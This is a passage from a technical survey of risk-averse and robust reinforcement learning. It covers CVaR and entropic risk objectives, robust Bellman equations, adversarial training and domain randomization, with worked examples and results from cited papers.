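The appropriate adversary depends on what might change. According to *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025), an adversary who chooses one fixed set of transitions represents a world that differs from the simulator but follows constant rules. An adversary who reacts to the history can represent variables that the agent does not observe and the simulator leaves out. CVaR assumes the second kind, so it also prepares the agent for changes that a world with constant rules could not produce.

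The budget also makes it hard to find the best policy. Chow and colleagues proposed adding the current risk level to the state and planning backwards from the last step. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, confirm that this method gives the right CVaR for a fixed policy, but prove that it can choose a suboptimal one. The agent should commit to a policy before the adversary responds, but the method lets the agent adapt its action to a shift the adversary has already chosen, so the calculated result can be better than any real policy can achieve. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, add an example in which no single policy of this type is optimal for every initial risk level.

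### Applying the risk measure at every step

Planning is much easier if the risk measure is applied separately at each step, to the next reward plus the value of what follows. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and Risk-Sensitivity in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that for certain risk measures this is equivalent to planning for the worst case in a robust Markov decision process, where an adversary can choose any transitions in an uncertainty set. With CVaR, the limit on how much the adversary can change the transition probabilities resets at every step.

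Step-by-step CVaR can be extremely cautious. In the example with three coins, at $\alpha = 0.5$ the adversary can make tails certain on every toss, so the value is 0 instead of 0.75. But step-by-step CVaR can also be less cautious than CVaR of the total return. Suppose the agent wins a prize of 100 with probability 1/4. If a single draw decides the result, the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.8$ is 6.25. If the agent instead has to win two fair tosses in a row, the chance of the prize is the same, but step-by-step CVaR gives about 14. Its value depends on when the agent learns the result as well as on the distribution of returns.

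Entropic risk avoids this problem when there is no discounting. The KL divergence between two distributions over rollouts is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so the adversary's penalty also splits into steps. Applying the measure at each step therefore gives the same value as applying it to the total return. Grand-Clément notes that, under fairly general assumptions, entropic risk and its two limits, the expected return and the worst possible return, are the only measures with this property. Osogami had already shown that maximizing an exponential utility is equivalent to planning against an adversary with a KL penalty.

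Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, extend the equivalence to tasks with discounting and an unlimited horizon. For entropic risk, the risk-sensitive value of a state is the solution of

$$V(s) = \max_a\Big\{r(s,a) - \frac{\gamma}{\theta}\ln\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{-\theta V(s')}\big]\Big\}.$$

The corresponding "soft robust" problem is

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\hat P_0,\hat P_1,\dots}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(r_t + \frac{\gamma}{\theta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat P_t\,\|\,P\big)\Big)\right],$$

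where the adversary can choose any transitions $\hat P_t$ but pays for each departure from the training transitions $P$. They prove that the two problems give every policy the same value and have the same optimal value. An optimal policy needs to know only the current state, and the worst transitions stay the same over time. The theorem covers a wide class of risk measures, each with its own penalty. A penalty of zero inside an uncertainty set and infinity outside it gives the ordinary robust problem.

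With discounting, this value is generally no longer the entropic risk of the total return. Later rewards have less weight in the total return, so its entropic risk would use a smaller $\theta$ at later steps, but the equation above uses the same $\theta$ at every step.

### Changes that the link does not cover

Both dual forms only reweight outcomes that had some probability in training. Multiplying a probability of zero by ten leaves it at zero, and the KL divergence to a distribution that includes a new outcome is infinite. Policy A therefore has a value of 1 under every measure at every level of caution, even if a failure that never happened in training could later reduce its return to −1,000.

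Small changes to the outcomes themselves cause the same difficulty. If A's return falls from 1 to 0.99, the KL divergence is infinite. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, mention the Wasserstein distance as an alternative. It measures how far probability has to move along the scale of outcomes, so this change would have a distance of only 0.01. However, they note that using it weakens the statistical justification for the worst-case approach.

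A cautious policy may still cope with new situations. When Chow and colleagues moved the obstacles in a grid world after training, their CVaR policy crashed far less often than the ordinary one. The theorem doesn't directly explain this, because some obstacles were now in places where the agent had never encountered one. More likely, a policy that keeps its distance from known obstacles also has more room to avoid unexpected ones.

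Changed observations need to be treated separately from changed transitions. If the agent's camera starts to mirror the image, the world's transitions stay the same, but a deterministic policy will take actions in states where it never took them before, producing rollouts that had zero probability in training. *Seeing is not Believing* (2023) distinguishes work on disturbed observations and actions from work on changed transitions, and *RobustRLlib* (2026) adds another kind of shift, delays between observing and acting.

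Heavy lower tails are a problem even when every outcome is familiar. If losses have a heavy tail, the average of $e^{-\theta X}$ is infinite for every $\theta > 0$. The entropic risk of every such policy is then minus infinity, so it cannot rank them. As with heavy-tailed reward errors, the adversary can make enormous losses slightly more likely while barely increasing the KL divergence. Kruse and colleagues prove that when losses are lognormal or Pareto, there are distributions with an infinite mean at arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

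Stricter divergences help only partly. Kruse and colleagues also study polynomial divergences, which rank shifts in the same order as Rényi divergences. These suit Pareto losses, but around a lognormal distribution they exclude any distribution with a heavier tail than a lognormal of slightly larger variance. That may be too optimistic, because it is rarely possible to tell from limited data which kind of heavy tail a process has. Kruse and colleagues therefore propose a family of divergences in between. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) finds that even polynomial divergences significantly inflate the worst-case tail risk when losses follow a power law, because the uncertainty set always includes a heavier power law.

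CVaR stays finite whenever the mean does, because the worst-case shift it corresponds to makes no outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a mean of 1 and infinite variance (a tail index of 2), the CVaR of the return at the 1% level is −10. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) extends part of the link between robust planning and risk measures to sequential tasks with unbounded costs, under conditions that keep the relevant averages finite.

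An infinite entropic risk is easy to miss because any estimate from a finite sample is finite. With $n$ rollouts, the estimate is at most $(\ln n)/\theta$ above the worst observed return, or about 690 points for 1,000 rollouts at $\theta = 0.01$. When losses are much larger than that, the estimate mostly reflects the worst rollout and tends to keep falling as rollouts are added.

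## Risk-averse training

Most methods for training a policy on entropic risk or CVaR run the current policy, look at the returns, and adjust the policy a little, as ordinary training does. They differ from ordinary training in how much each rollout counts. The main difficulty is that learning to be cautious depends on seeing the worst outcomes, which are rare.

### A policy gradient for exponential utility

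REINFORCE adjusts the policy's parameters along the gradient of the expected return:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[G] = \mathbb{E}\Big[G\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Each rollout's return $G$ is thus the weight on making its actions more likely. To maximize entropic risk, the risk-adjusted average based on $e^{-\theta G}$, the algorithm replaces $G$ with the weight

$$w(G) = \frac{1}{\theta}\left(1-\frac{e^{-\theta G}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{-\theta G}]}\right).$$

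The fraction comes from differentiating the logarithm in the entropic risk. Adding the constant $1/\theta$ gives the weights a mean of zero without changing the expected gradient.

Entropic risk keeps a rollout's weight in the policy update below $1/\theta$, however high its return. If a policy returns 1,000 once in 500 rollouts and otherwise 0, ordinary training with the mean return subtracted gives the large return a weight of 998, while entropic risk with $\theta = 0.01$ gives it just under 100. The weight on a loss has no such limit. If one rollout in a batch of 1,000 loses 1,000 points and the others return 0, its weight is about −96,000. One large loss can therefore determine the whole update, which makes learning erratic when losses have a heavy tail.

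Noorani and colleagues trained cart-pole agents with a pole of length 0.5, then tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. The ordinary agent did much worse at the new lengths, while the performance of the agent trained on an exponential criterion dropped less. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test without distribution shift, in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each step costs 1 point and a fall costs 30. The agent slips 2% of the time in the row nearest the cliff and never in the top row. Ordinary Q-learning took the short route along the edge, as did an exponential-utility version with $\theta = 0.0001$. Agents trained with larger $\theta$ were more cautious.

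### Deliveries under changed demand

In *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024) tested entropic risk on a task in which demand changes after training. They adapted soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates their values. A bonus for acting randomly keeps the agent exploring.

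The agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid for 200 steps. Items appear at random and disappear after ten steps. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 15 for delivering an item to a fixed cell. During training, one probability map determines where items appear. The test uses this map and eleven others.

The researchers measured each agent's gain over a greedy rule that heads for the most profitable item within reach. On a new map, they divided this gain by that of an ordinary agent trained on that map. They also tested ordinary soft actor-critic and two alternative methods for making an agent robust: moving a share of the training items to random cells, and keeping the bonus for randomness until training ends.

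| Method | Share of the achievable gain under new maps | Effect on the training map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soft actor-critic | 20% | (baseline) |
| Entropic risk | up to 53% | better, unless θ is too large |
| At least 40% of items moved | about 60–80% | better with few items moved, worse with many |
| Lasting bonus for randomness | up to 60% | worse |

Risk aversion did not reduce performance on the training map. Enders and colleagues suggest that penalizing variance makes learning steadier, so the agent finds a better policy even for the original conditions. Performance on new maps was best at $\theta = 2$. With larger values, training became unstable and performance eventually collapsed. Enders and colleagues trained each setting three times and tested only the run with the best validation score, so the test results leave out much of this instability.

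The improvement probably does not come from entropic risk itself. An exact version of the algorithm learns the exponentials of the values, but it was numerically unstable. The practical version learns the values directly and uses a single sampled next state for each update. With only one next state, the logarithm undoes the exponential, so the critic averages over next states like an ordinary critic. For example, if the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, entropic risk at $\theta = 1$ gives a value of 0.69, but the critic learns a value of 5. Only the randomness of the agent's own next action still lowers the estimate. Enders and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut is biased and report that it works well, but entropic risk's guarantee against changed conditions does not cover an agent trained this way.

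### Training on the worst rollouts

*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) introduced the usual policy gradient for CVaR. The agent collects $N$ rollouts and finds the return $\hat q_\alpha$ that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest. It then estimates

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,G_i\le \hat q_\alpha}(G_i-\hat q_\alpha)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

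Every weight in this sum is zero or negative, so the agent learns only what to avoid, and only from its worst rollouts. It discards the other rollouts, which make up 95% of its data at $\alpha = 0.05$.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls the resulting failure "blindness to success". In the paper's maze, reaching the goal earns 16 points. A short route passes a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes away 32 points on average. The short route has the higher average return, while a longer route around the zone has the higher CVaR. Early in training, about 90% of rollouts reach neither the goal nor the guard, and all have the same low return. Every rollout in the worst 5% then has exactly the return $\hat q_\alpha$, so all the weights are zero and the policy stops changing. If the agent happens to reach the goal by the long route,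 the update ignores that rollout because its return is too high to be in the worst 5%.

If each update uses only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of $N$ rollouts, and a fraction $\beta > \alpha$ of rollouts shares the lowest return, the probability that the policy escapes this plateau within $n$ updates is provably at most $n e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$. With 400 rollouts per update, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the bound is about one in 80 million over a million updates.

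Their remedy starts with $\alpha = 1$, which is ordinary training, and gradually lowers it. It also samples dangerous conditions more often, such as the guard appearing, and adjusts the sample weights to compensate. If the agent could sample only from the worst fraction $\alpha$, the variance of the gradient would fall to at most $\alpha$ times its usual value. But sampling this way requires a simulator or some other control over the conditions.

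Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every rollout and replace its return with $\min(G, C)$, where $C$ is a cap. Capping cannot raise the worst fraction of returns, and it limits all the others to $C$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(G,C)] \le \alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) + (1-\alpha)\,C.$$

If the cap $C$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of returns under the best policy for CVaR, that policy reaches equality, and no other policy can score higher. Nobody knows this quantile in advance, so the algorithm gradually moves the cap towards the current policy's quantile and never lets it fall below a chosen minimum.

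The table shows the outcomes of six training runs of each method on a version of the guarded maze, with $\alpha = 0.05$. CVaR-PPO applies PPO to the worst 5% of rollouts.

| Method | Long, safe route | Short route | Never reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return Capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Another test was a betting game, in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six even-money bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the CVaR gradient taught the agent to stop betting, although the best policy for CVaR does bet. Even betting a quarter of its current tokens each time would leave the agent with about 17 on average in the worst fifth of games. Return Capping did better than the CVaR gradient and CVaR-PPO. Its weakness is the minimum cap. In the mazes, the theoretically correct minimum led agents to the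 short route, and a lower one worked better.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a gradient for all quantiles below $\alpha$ to the CVaR gradient. CVaR is the average of these quantiles. Unlike CVaR, a quantile allows planning one step at a time, so every rollout can contribute. In another version of the maze, Luo and Delage updated the policy after every 20 rollouts, and the plain CVaR gradient at $\alpha = 0.1$ used only two of them. Over ten training runs, the plain gradient failed, Return Capping found the safe route in only some runs, and the new method found it reliably. Luo and Delage have not proved that their quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point.

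Their other two tests are less informative because the agent can avoid the risk without lowering its average return. In Lunar Lander, landing on the right adds a random reward with a mean of zero, and the pendulum task has a similar region. Mead and colleagues had noticed this problem in Lunar Lander and added 70 points for landing on the right. Return Capping still learned to land on the left after that change, but it needed a minimum cap taken from an ordinary policy, which took another 400,000 steps to train.

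*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines an ordinary policy with an adjustable cautious one. This helps mainly when the two policies act alike in most states. In a version of Lunar Lander with an extra 70 points, the two land in different places, and the mixture became the ordinary policy.

### Learning the whole distribution of returns

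Distributional reinforcement learning avoids discarding rollouts by learning the distribution of the return, $Z(s,a)$, instead of only its mean. It relies on the relation

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} r + \gamma Z(s',a'),$$

where the symbol means that both sides have the same distribution. A network can represent $Z$ by a list of quantiles. To learn the quantile at level $\tau$, it minimizes a loss that weights underestimates by $\tau$ and overestimates by $1-\tau$. At $\tau = 0.1$, overestimates cost nine times as much, so the estimate settles where only a tenth of returns lie below it.

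The agent can then choose its actions by the lower part of the distribution. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, give each action the score

$$U(s,a) = \eta\,\mathbb{E}[Z(s,a)] + (1-\eta)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z(s,a)].$$

At $\eta = 1$ the method is ordinary Q-learning with extra information, and at $\eta = 0$ only the worst returns count. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

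In *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020) trained three simulated walking robots in this way. Their critic produces 51 sample returns for each action, and the actor maximizes the average of the lowest ones. In testing, they added random noise to the motor forces. On one robot, every cautious policy beat the ordinary one at every noise level, including zero. The best policy for the second robot was trained on the worst 90% of returns, and the best for the third on the worst half. As in the delivery task, moderate caution reduced performance little or not at all under the original conditions.

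### Caution that changes along the way

Choosing each action to maximize the CVaR of the future return does not generally maximize the CVaR of the whole return. Suppose a coin toss first pays 100 for heads and nothing for tails. The agent then chooses between a certain 10 points and a gamble that pays 0 or 30 with equal probability. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the worst half of rollouts are the ones that begin with tails, so the agent should gamble after tails, which raises the CVaR of the whole return from 10 to 15. But the gamble alone has a CVaR of 0, so an agent that considers only future rewards takes the 10 points.

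A risk measure is time-consistent if the plan that is best at the start is still best when the agent reaches later steps. The CVaR of the whole return is not time-consistent. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) reports a 2022 proof by Lim and Malik that the usual distributional methods are optimal neither for the CVaR of the whole return nor for a CVaR applied at every step. These methods carry the full return distribution backwards from later steps but choose each action as if the task began at that step.

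Adding the current risk level to the state does not solve the problem, as the previous section explained. In an example from Hau and colleagues, this method predicts a CVaR of 100 for actions whose true CVaR is 0.

A method published by Bäuerle and Ott in 2011 does work. It adds the total reward so far to the state and uses the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_y\Big\{y-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(y-G,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

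For a fixed $y$, the agent only has to minimize its average shortfall below $y$, which is an ordinary learning problem. In the example, with $y = 30$, the gamble after tails has an average shortfall of 15, compared with 20 for the certain payment, so the agent gambles. However, the agent gets no feedback until the rollout ends. Return Capping solves the same problem with $C$ in place of $y$, but it rewards the agent at each step with the change in its capped total.

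Many practical methods use policies that depend only on the current state. Such a policy cannot account for whether earlier rewards in the episode were high or low, so it may not achieve the best CVaR.

*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) avoids the problem for tasks that never end by applying the risk measure to the long-run distribution of single rewards. The best policy then needs only the current state as input. This protects against individual bad steps but captures little of how a long run of them adds up.

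Ni and Lai (2024), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, study CVaR when the transitions are also uncertain. If a shift can make any outcome at most $K$ times as likely, the worst possible CVaR at level $\alpha$ equals the original CVaR at level $\alpha/K$. For example, to protect the worst 10% of outcomes against a doubling in likelihood, a designer would train on the worst 5%. However, Ni and Lai apply the limit to each transition, and the increases can multiply over a rollout, so this correction is reliable only for one step. They also plan with the method that Hau and colleagues showed can fail.

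### Estimating the tail from few rollouts

With 10,000 rollouts, the CVaR at the 0.1% level is an average of just ten returns. Extreme value theory instead uses moderately bad rollouts to estimate the rest of the tail. Let $X$ be the loss, or the negative of the return, and choose a high threshold $u$. Theorems from the 1970s show that, for a wide class of distributions, the excess above $u$ approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

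$$P(X-u>y \mid X>u) \approx \Big(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the heaviness of the tail. A positive $\xi$ gives a power law with index $1/\xi$, and $\xi = 0$ gives an exponential tail. Once $\sigma$ and $\xi$ fit the observed excesses, and if $\xi$ is below 1, the average loss in the worst fraction $\alpha$ is

$$u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right], \qquad s=\frac{P(X>u)}{\alpha}.$$

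Suppose 500 of the 10,000 rollouts lose more than 20 points, and the fit gives $\sigma = 10$ and $\xi = 0.4$. The average loss in the worst 0.1% is then about 194. If $\xi$ were 0.3, it would be about 141. The estimate uses 500 rollouts instead of ten, but it depends heavily on the fitted $\xi$, which has a standard error of at least about 0.06. A lower threshold provides more data but may include losses that do not follow the formula.

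Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, found that estimating conditional value at risk (CVaR) with extreme value theory is more accurate than using a sample average for some distributions, and used the estimate to choose actions in bandit problems. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) fits the same tail model, a generalized Pareto distribution, to the tail of a learned return distribution. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) trains a policy to optimize the CVaR estimate, but computes the gradient by changing one parameter at a time, which is impractical for a neural network.

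In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) remove this obstacle by differentiating the formula directly. They tested it on an agent that has sold an option and must pay any amount by which a share price exceeds 140 after 63 trading days. The price starts at 100 and occasionally jumps upwards. The agent trades the share daily to offset what it may owe. They trained one network on the plain CVaR at the 0.1% level and an identical one on the extreme-value estimate, then tested both on 100,000 ordinary scenarios and on 3,000 drawn from the 0.1% of scenarios with the largest option payoffs.

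| Loss | Plain CVaR | Extreme-value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenarios, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary scenarios, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme scenarios, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme scenarios, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme scenarios, maximum | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The advantage in extreme scenarios persisted when Pérez Mendoza and Godin cut the training data from 400,000 simulated price paths to 50,000. But in a separate comparison over four training runs, both methods ended with about the same CVaR at the 0.1% level, the quantity they were meant to minimize, although the extreme-value version got there faster. The large improvement therefore applies to one kind of extreme scenario, and Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading it as an equal reduction in overall risk.

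The method also underestimates $\xi$ for tails with infinite variance, where $\xi$ is at least one half. It estimates $\xi$ from the mean $\bar Y$ and variance $S^2$ of the excesses as $\tfrac12(1-\bar Y^2/S^2)$, which is always below one half. No version of the approach can predict a disaster that has no milder form. For example, if a delivery robot's trips end in either success or destruction, the successful trips hold no information about how likely destruction is.

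### Agents that stop betting

The PPO agents that Baumann and colleagues trained on a risk-averse exponential utility refused every bet in the coin-toss game at every level of risk aversion tried. This kept their wealth at 100 but prevented any growth.

Baumann and colleagues explain that the exponential suits returns that grow more and more slowly, whereas wealth in this game grows exponentially. The best stake shows the mismatch. For an amount $x$, it satisfies

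$$0.5\,e^{-0.5\theta x}=0.4\,e^{0.4\theta x}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{\ln 1.25}{0.9\,\theta}\approx\frac{0.25}{\theta}.$$

This amount does not depend on wealth. At $\theta = 0.01$, the agent should stake about 25 points. That is 25% of its wealth when it has 100 points, which is the fraction that maximizes growth, but only 0.25% when it has 10,000. After 1,000 rounds, its wealth would typically reach about 1,300 points, compared with 49,800 if it always staked 25% of its wealth. At $\theta = 1$, the agent is very cautious and should stake only a quarter of a point, so refusing every bet is close to optimal. A mildly cautious agent that refuses every bet has failed to learn.

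CVaR can also lead an agent to stop betting, depending on the period over which it measures risk. In a single round, the coin lands tails in all of the worst 10% of outcomes, so an agent that applies CVaR at every step never bets, however long the game. Over a whole game of 1,000 rounds, betting a quarter of current wealth each round leaves the worst 10% of gamblers with about 190 on average, compared with 100 if they refuse to bet. A designer who wants both safety and growth therefore has to choose how cautious the agent should be, over what period to measure risk, and whether caution should scale with wealth.

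## Training for changed conditions

Risk-averse training prepares a policy for changed conditions only indirectly, by giving more weight to bad outcomes. Designers can also build the changes into training. They can plan for the worst environment in a chosen set, train a second agent to disrupt the first, or vary the simulator at random. With each approach, they must decide beforehand which changes to include.

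### The robust Bellman equation

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition rule with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, a collection of rules that might turn out to be true. The policy should have the highest expected return under the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Most algorithms solve this one step at a time with the robust Bellman equation,

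$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big],$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains the transition probabilities considered possible after action $a$ in state $s$. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary equation for the best policy.

For example, the delivery robot earns 90 points on a direct trip but has a 1% chance of destruction, while a safe trip always earns 80. Suppose the current estimate is that a working robot will earn another 500 points, without discounting. The crowd on the direct route is unpredictable, so the set for that route allows the chance of destruction to be up to 5 percentage points higher. The safe route is well known, so its set allows an increase of only up to 1 percentage point.

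| Route | Ordinary update | Robust update |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.99 × 590 = 584.1 | 0.94 × 590 = 554.6 |
| Safe | 1.00 × 580 = 580.0 | 0.99 × 580 = 574.2 |

Unlike the ordinary update, which selects the direct route, the robust update selects the safe one and raises the estimated value of a working robot from 500 to 574.2. Further updates bring the estimate to 7,920, where it stops changing.

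These sets limit total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some outcomes to others. Unlike CVaR and entropic risk, they can include an outcome that never occurred in training, such as the robot's destruction on the safe route.

### Why each state and action has its own set

The equation finds the worst transition for one state and action at a time. This works if the adversary's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choices for others, a property called rectangularity. Real changes are often linked. Suppose the robot has to cross two bridges, and a street festival will block one of them, making the robot lose 30 points. The true worst case is a loss of 30, but if each bridge has its own set of possible transitions, the adversary can block both, so the robot plans for a loss of 60.

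Wang and colleagues also study sets defined for each state rather than for each state and action. Suppose a robot must choose between two corridors, and an adversary blocks one of them. If each action has its own set, the adversary can block whichever corridor the robot chooses, so the robot never gets through. With one set for the whole state, the adversary must commit to a corridor before the robot chooses, so a robot that tosses a coin gets through half the time.

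If the same corridor is blocked on every attempt, the robust Bellman equation can give the wrong answer. It gives a value of 50 successes in 100 attempts, but a robot that remembers its first attempt would average 99.5. Wang and colleagues examine 36 combinations of what each side knows, whether the agent can randomize, and the shape of the uncertainty set. The equation fails in cases where the agent could learn the adversary's choice from experience. If the adversary can instead block either corridor with probability one half on each attempt, memory does not help and the equation is correct.

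Against an adversary that never changes its rules, one proposed policy explores and uses its whole history. Its performance approaches the optimum as the horizon grows.

### Choosing the size of the set

Wang and colleagues warn that training against a weak adversary leaves out relevant changes, while training against a strong one makes the agent too cautious to be practical. Too strong an adversary can also make the agent reckless. In the table, the adversary can add the same chance of destruction to every trip on either route.

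| Added chance of destruction | Direct route, worst-case total | Safe route, worst-case total |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,910 | 3,920 |
| 5% | 1,410 | 1,520 |
| 10% | 728 | 720 |

With an adversary budget of 10%, the robot would last about ten trips on average, even on the safe route. Avoiding the crowd's additional 1% risk of destruction is not worth losing 10 points per trip, so the robust policy is to go through the crowd. Because the adversary's budget resets on every trip, a large budget leaves little expected future reward to protect. If the original transitions are deterministic and the worst state has a value of zero, a total-variation budget of 10% has exactly the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.891.

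A designer who can't specify a sensible set can penalize the adversary instead, as in the soft robust problem. Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm for this problem that learns from recorded transitions without first modeling them.

The amount of data needed to train a robust policy depends on how the set of possible environments is defined. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2023), Shi, Li and colleagues assume a simulator that can produce samples from any state. Finding a near-optimal robust policy never takes more samples, in order of magnitude, than finding a near-optimal ordinary one when the sets are based on total variation, but it can take far more when they are based on the chi-squared divergence.

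Learning is harder for an agent that can only act in the training environment. Lu, Zhong and colleagues proved in 2024 that such an agent cannot, in general, learn a robust policy efficiently, because the adversary may send it to states that it could not visit in training and so could not learn to recover from. They obtain an efficient algorithm by assuming that the worst state has a value of zero, which leaves nothing to learn about recovery.

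If the possible next states have no lower limit on their value, an uncertainty set that allows even a millionth of the probability to move freely among them can make the worst-case average value minus infinity for every action. Limiting how many times more likely each transition can become, as CVaR does, avoids this if the original average is finite.

### Robust to the environment, indifferent to luck

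Robust planning still averages over the randomness within each environment. If policy B, with its rare return of 911, has a slightly higher average than policy A in every environment in the set, B scores higher on the robust objective. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, distinguishes this randomness from uncertainty about which environment is the true one. More data can reduce only that uncertainty. Averaging over randomness makes sense for a policy that will run many times, because good and bad runs then even out.

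Rigter gives the agent a belief about which environment it is in, updates the belief as evidence arrives, and maximizes the CVaR of the total return. This protects against both harsh environments and bad luck in mild ones, because very low returns from either source reduce the CVaR.

Rigter also studies minimax regret, which compares a policy with the best possible policy for each environment and minimizes the largest shortfall. Suppose a cautious policy returns 5 in a harsh environment and 10 in a mild one, while a bold policy returns 4 and 90. Worst-case planning selects the cautious policy because its lowest return is 1 point higher. If these are the only two policies, the cautious one has a maximum regret of 80 and the bold one a maximum regret of 1, so minimax regret selects the bold policy.

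This can bring back the preference for rare large returns. If one environment in the set allows a return of 10,000, even if that environment is very unlikely, missing that return causes so much regret that the other environments hardly count.

### Training against an adversary

In adversarial training, a second agent disturbs the first and earns the negative of its reward. This method does not require a list of possible transitions. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained simulated robots this way in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The adversary applied limited forces to parts of the robot's body, such as its feet. The two agents took turns learning, and each one's policy stayed fixed while the other learned.

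In tests without disturbances, the best two-legged walking policy trained with an adversary averaged a return of 6,854, compared with 5,418 for the best policy trained without one. Adversarial training did not improve returns for a hopping robot, which scored 3,590 with it and 3,614 without it. The adversarially trained policies also coped better with changes in mass and friction, although the adversary had only pushed the robots. Comparing only the best policies leaves out the variation between training runs.

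Two learners with opposite goals may never converge. Suppose the agent chooses a number $x$, the adversary chooses $y$, and the agent's score is $xy$. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If both follow their gradients simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies their distance from this point by $\sqrt{1.01}$, so after 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far away as when they started. If they alternate single steps instead, they circle the point without approaching it.

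Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Başar showed in 2020 that simple alternating updates can make the controlled system unstable even in linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard test case in control theory. The mathematics of this case is well understood, so neural networks and noisy data cannot be the cause of the instability.

The adversary's strength also matters. If it can knock a robot over every time, all rollouts end in nearly the same low return and the robot learns nothing about walking. If it is too weak, the robot learns to resist only mild pushes. The designer can start with small forces and increase them as the robot improves, but still has to choose the final limit.

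Rigter's method RAMBO applies adversarial training to recorded data. It learns a model of the environment from the data, then trains that model as the adversary to produce low returns where the data is sparse. This makes the method pessimistic about unfamiliar actions.

### Randomizing the simulator

Domain randomization trains one policy in many simulated environments. Each rollout draws settings $\xi$, such as friction, mass or sensor noise, from a distribution chosen by the designer. The usual objective is an average over both environments and rollouts:

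$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big],$$

where $J(\pi,\xi)$ is the policy's expected return in environment $\xi$.

Ordinary domain randomization maximizes average return across simulated environments, which can favour a policy that fails in almost all of them. Suppose there are 100 environments. One policy returns 10 in each. Another exploits a physics error in a single simulator to return 2,000, and returns 0 in the other 99. Its average is 20, so ordinary domain randomization selects it. The steady policy does better on average return in the worst tenth of environments, with 10 compared to 0.

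Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues used this idea in *EPOpt* (2016). Their algorithm runs the policy in many sampled environments and updates it using only the worst fraction of rollouts. They trained a simulated hopping robot while varying its physical properties, including torso mass. Policies trained at one mass often failed at very different masses, whereas the policy trained on the worst tenth of rollouts worked across nearly the whole range. It also handled more combinations of physical properties than a policy trained on all rollouts.

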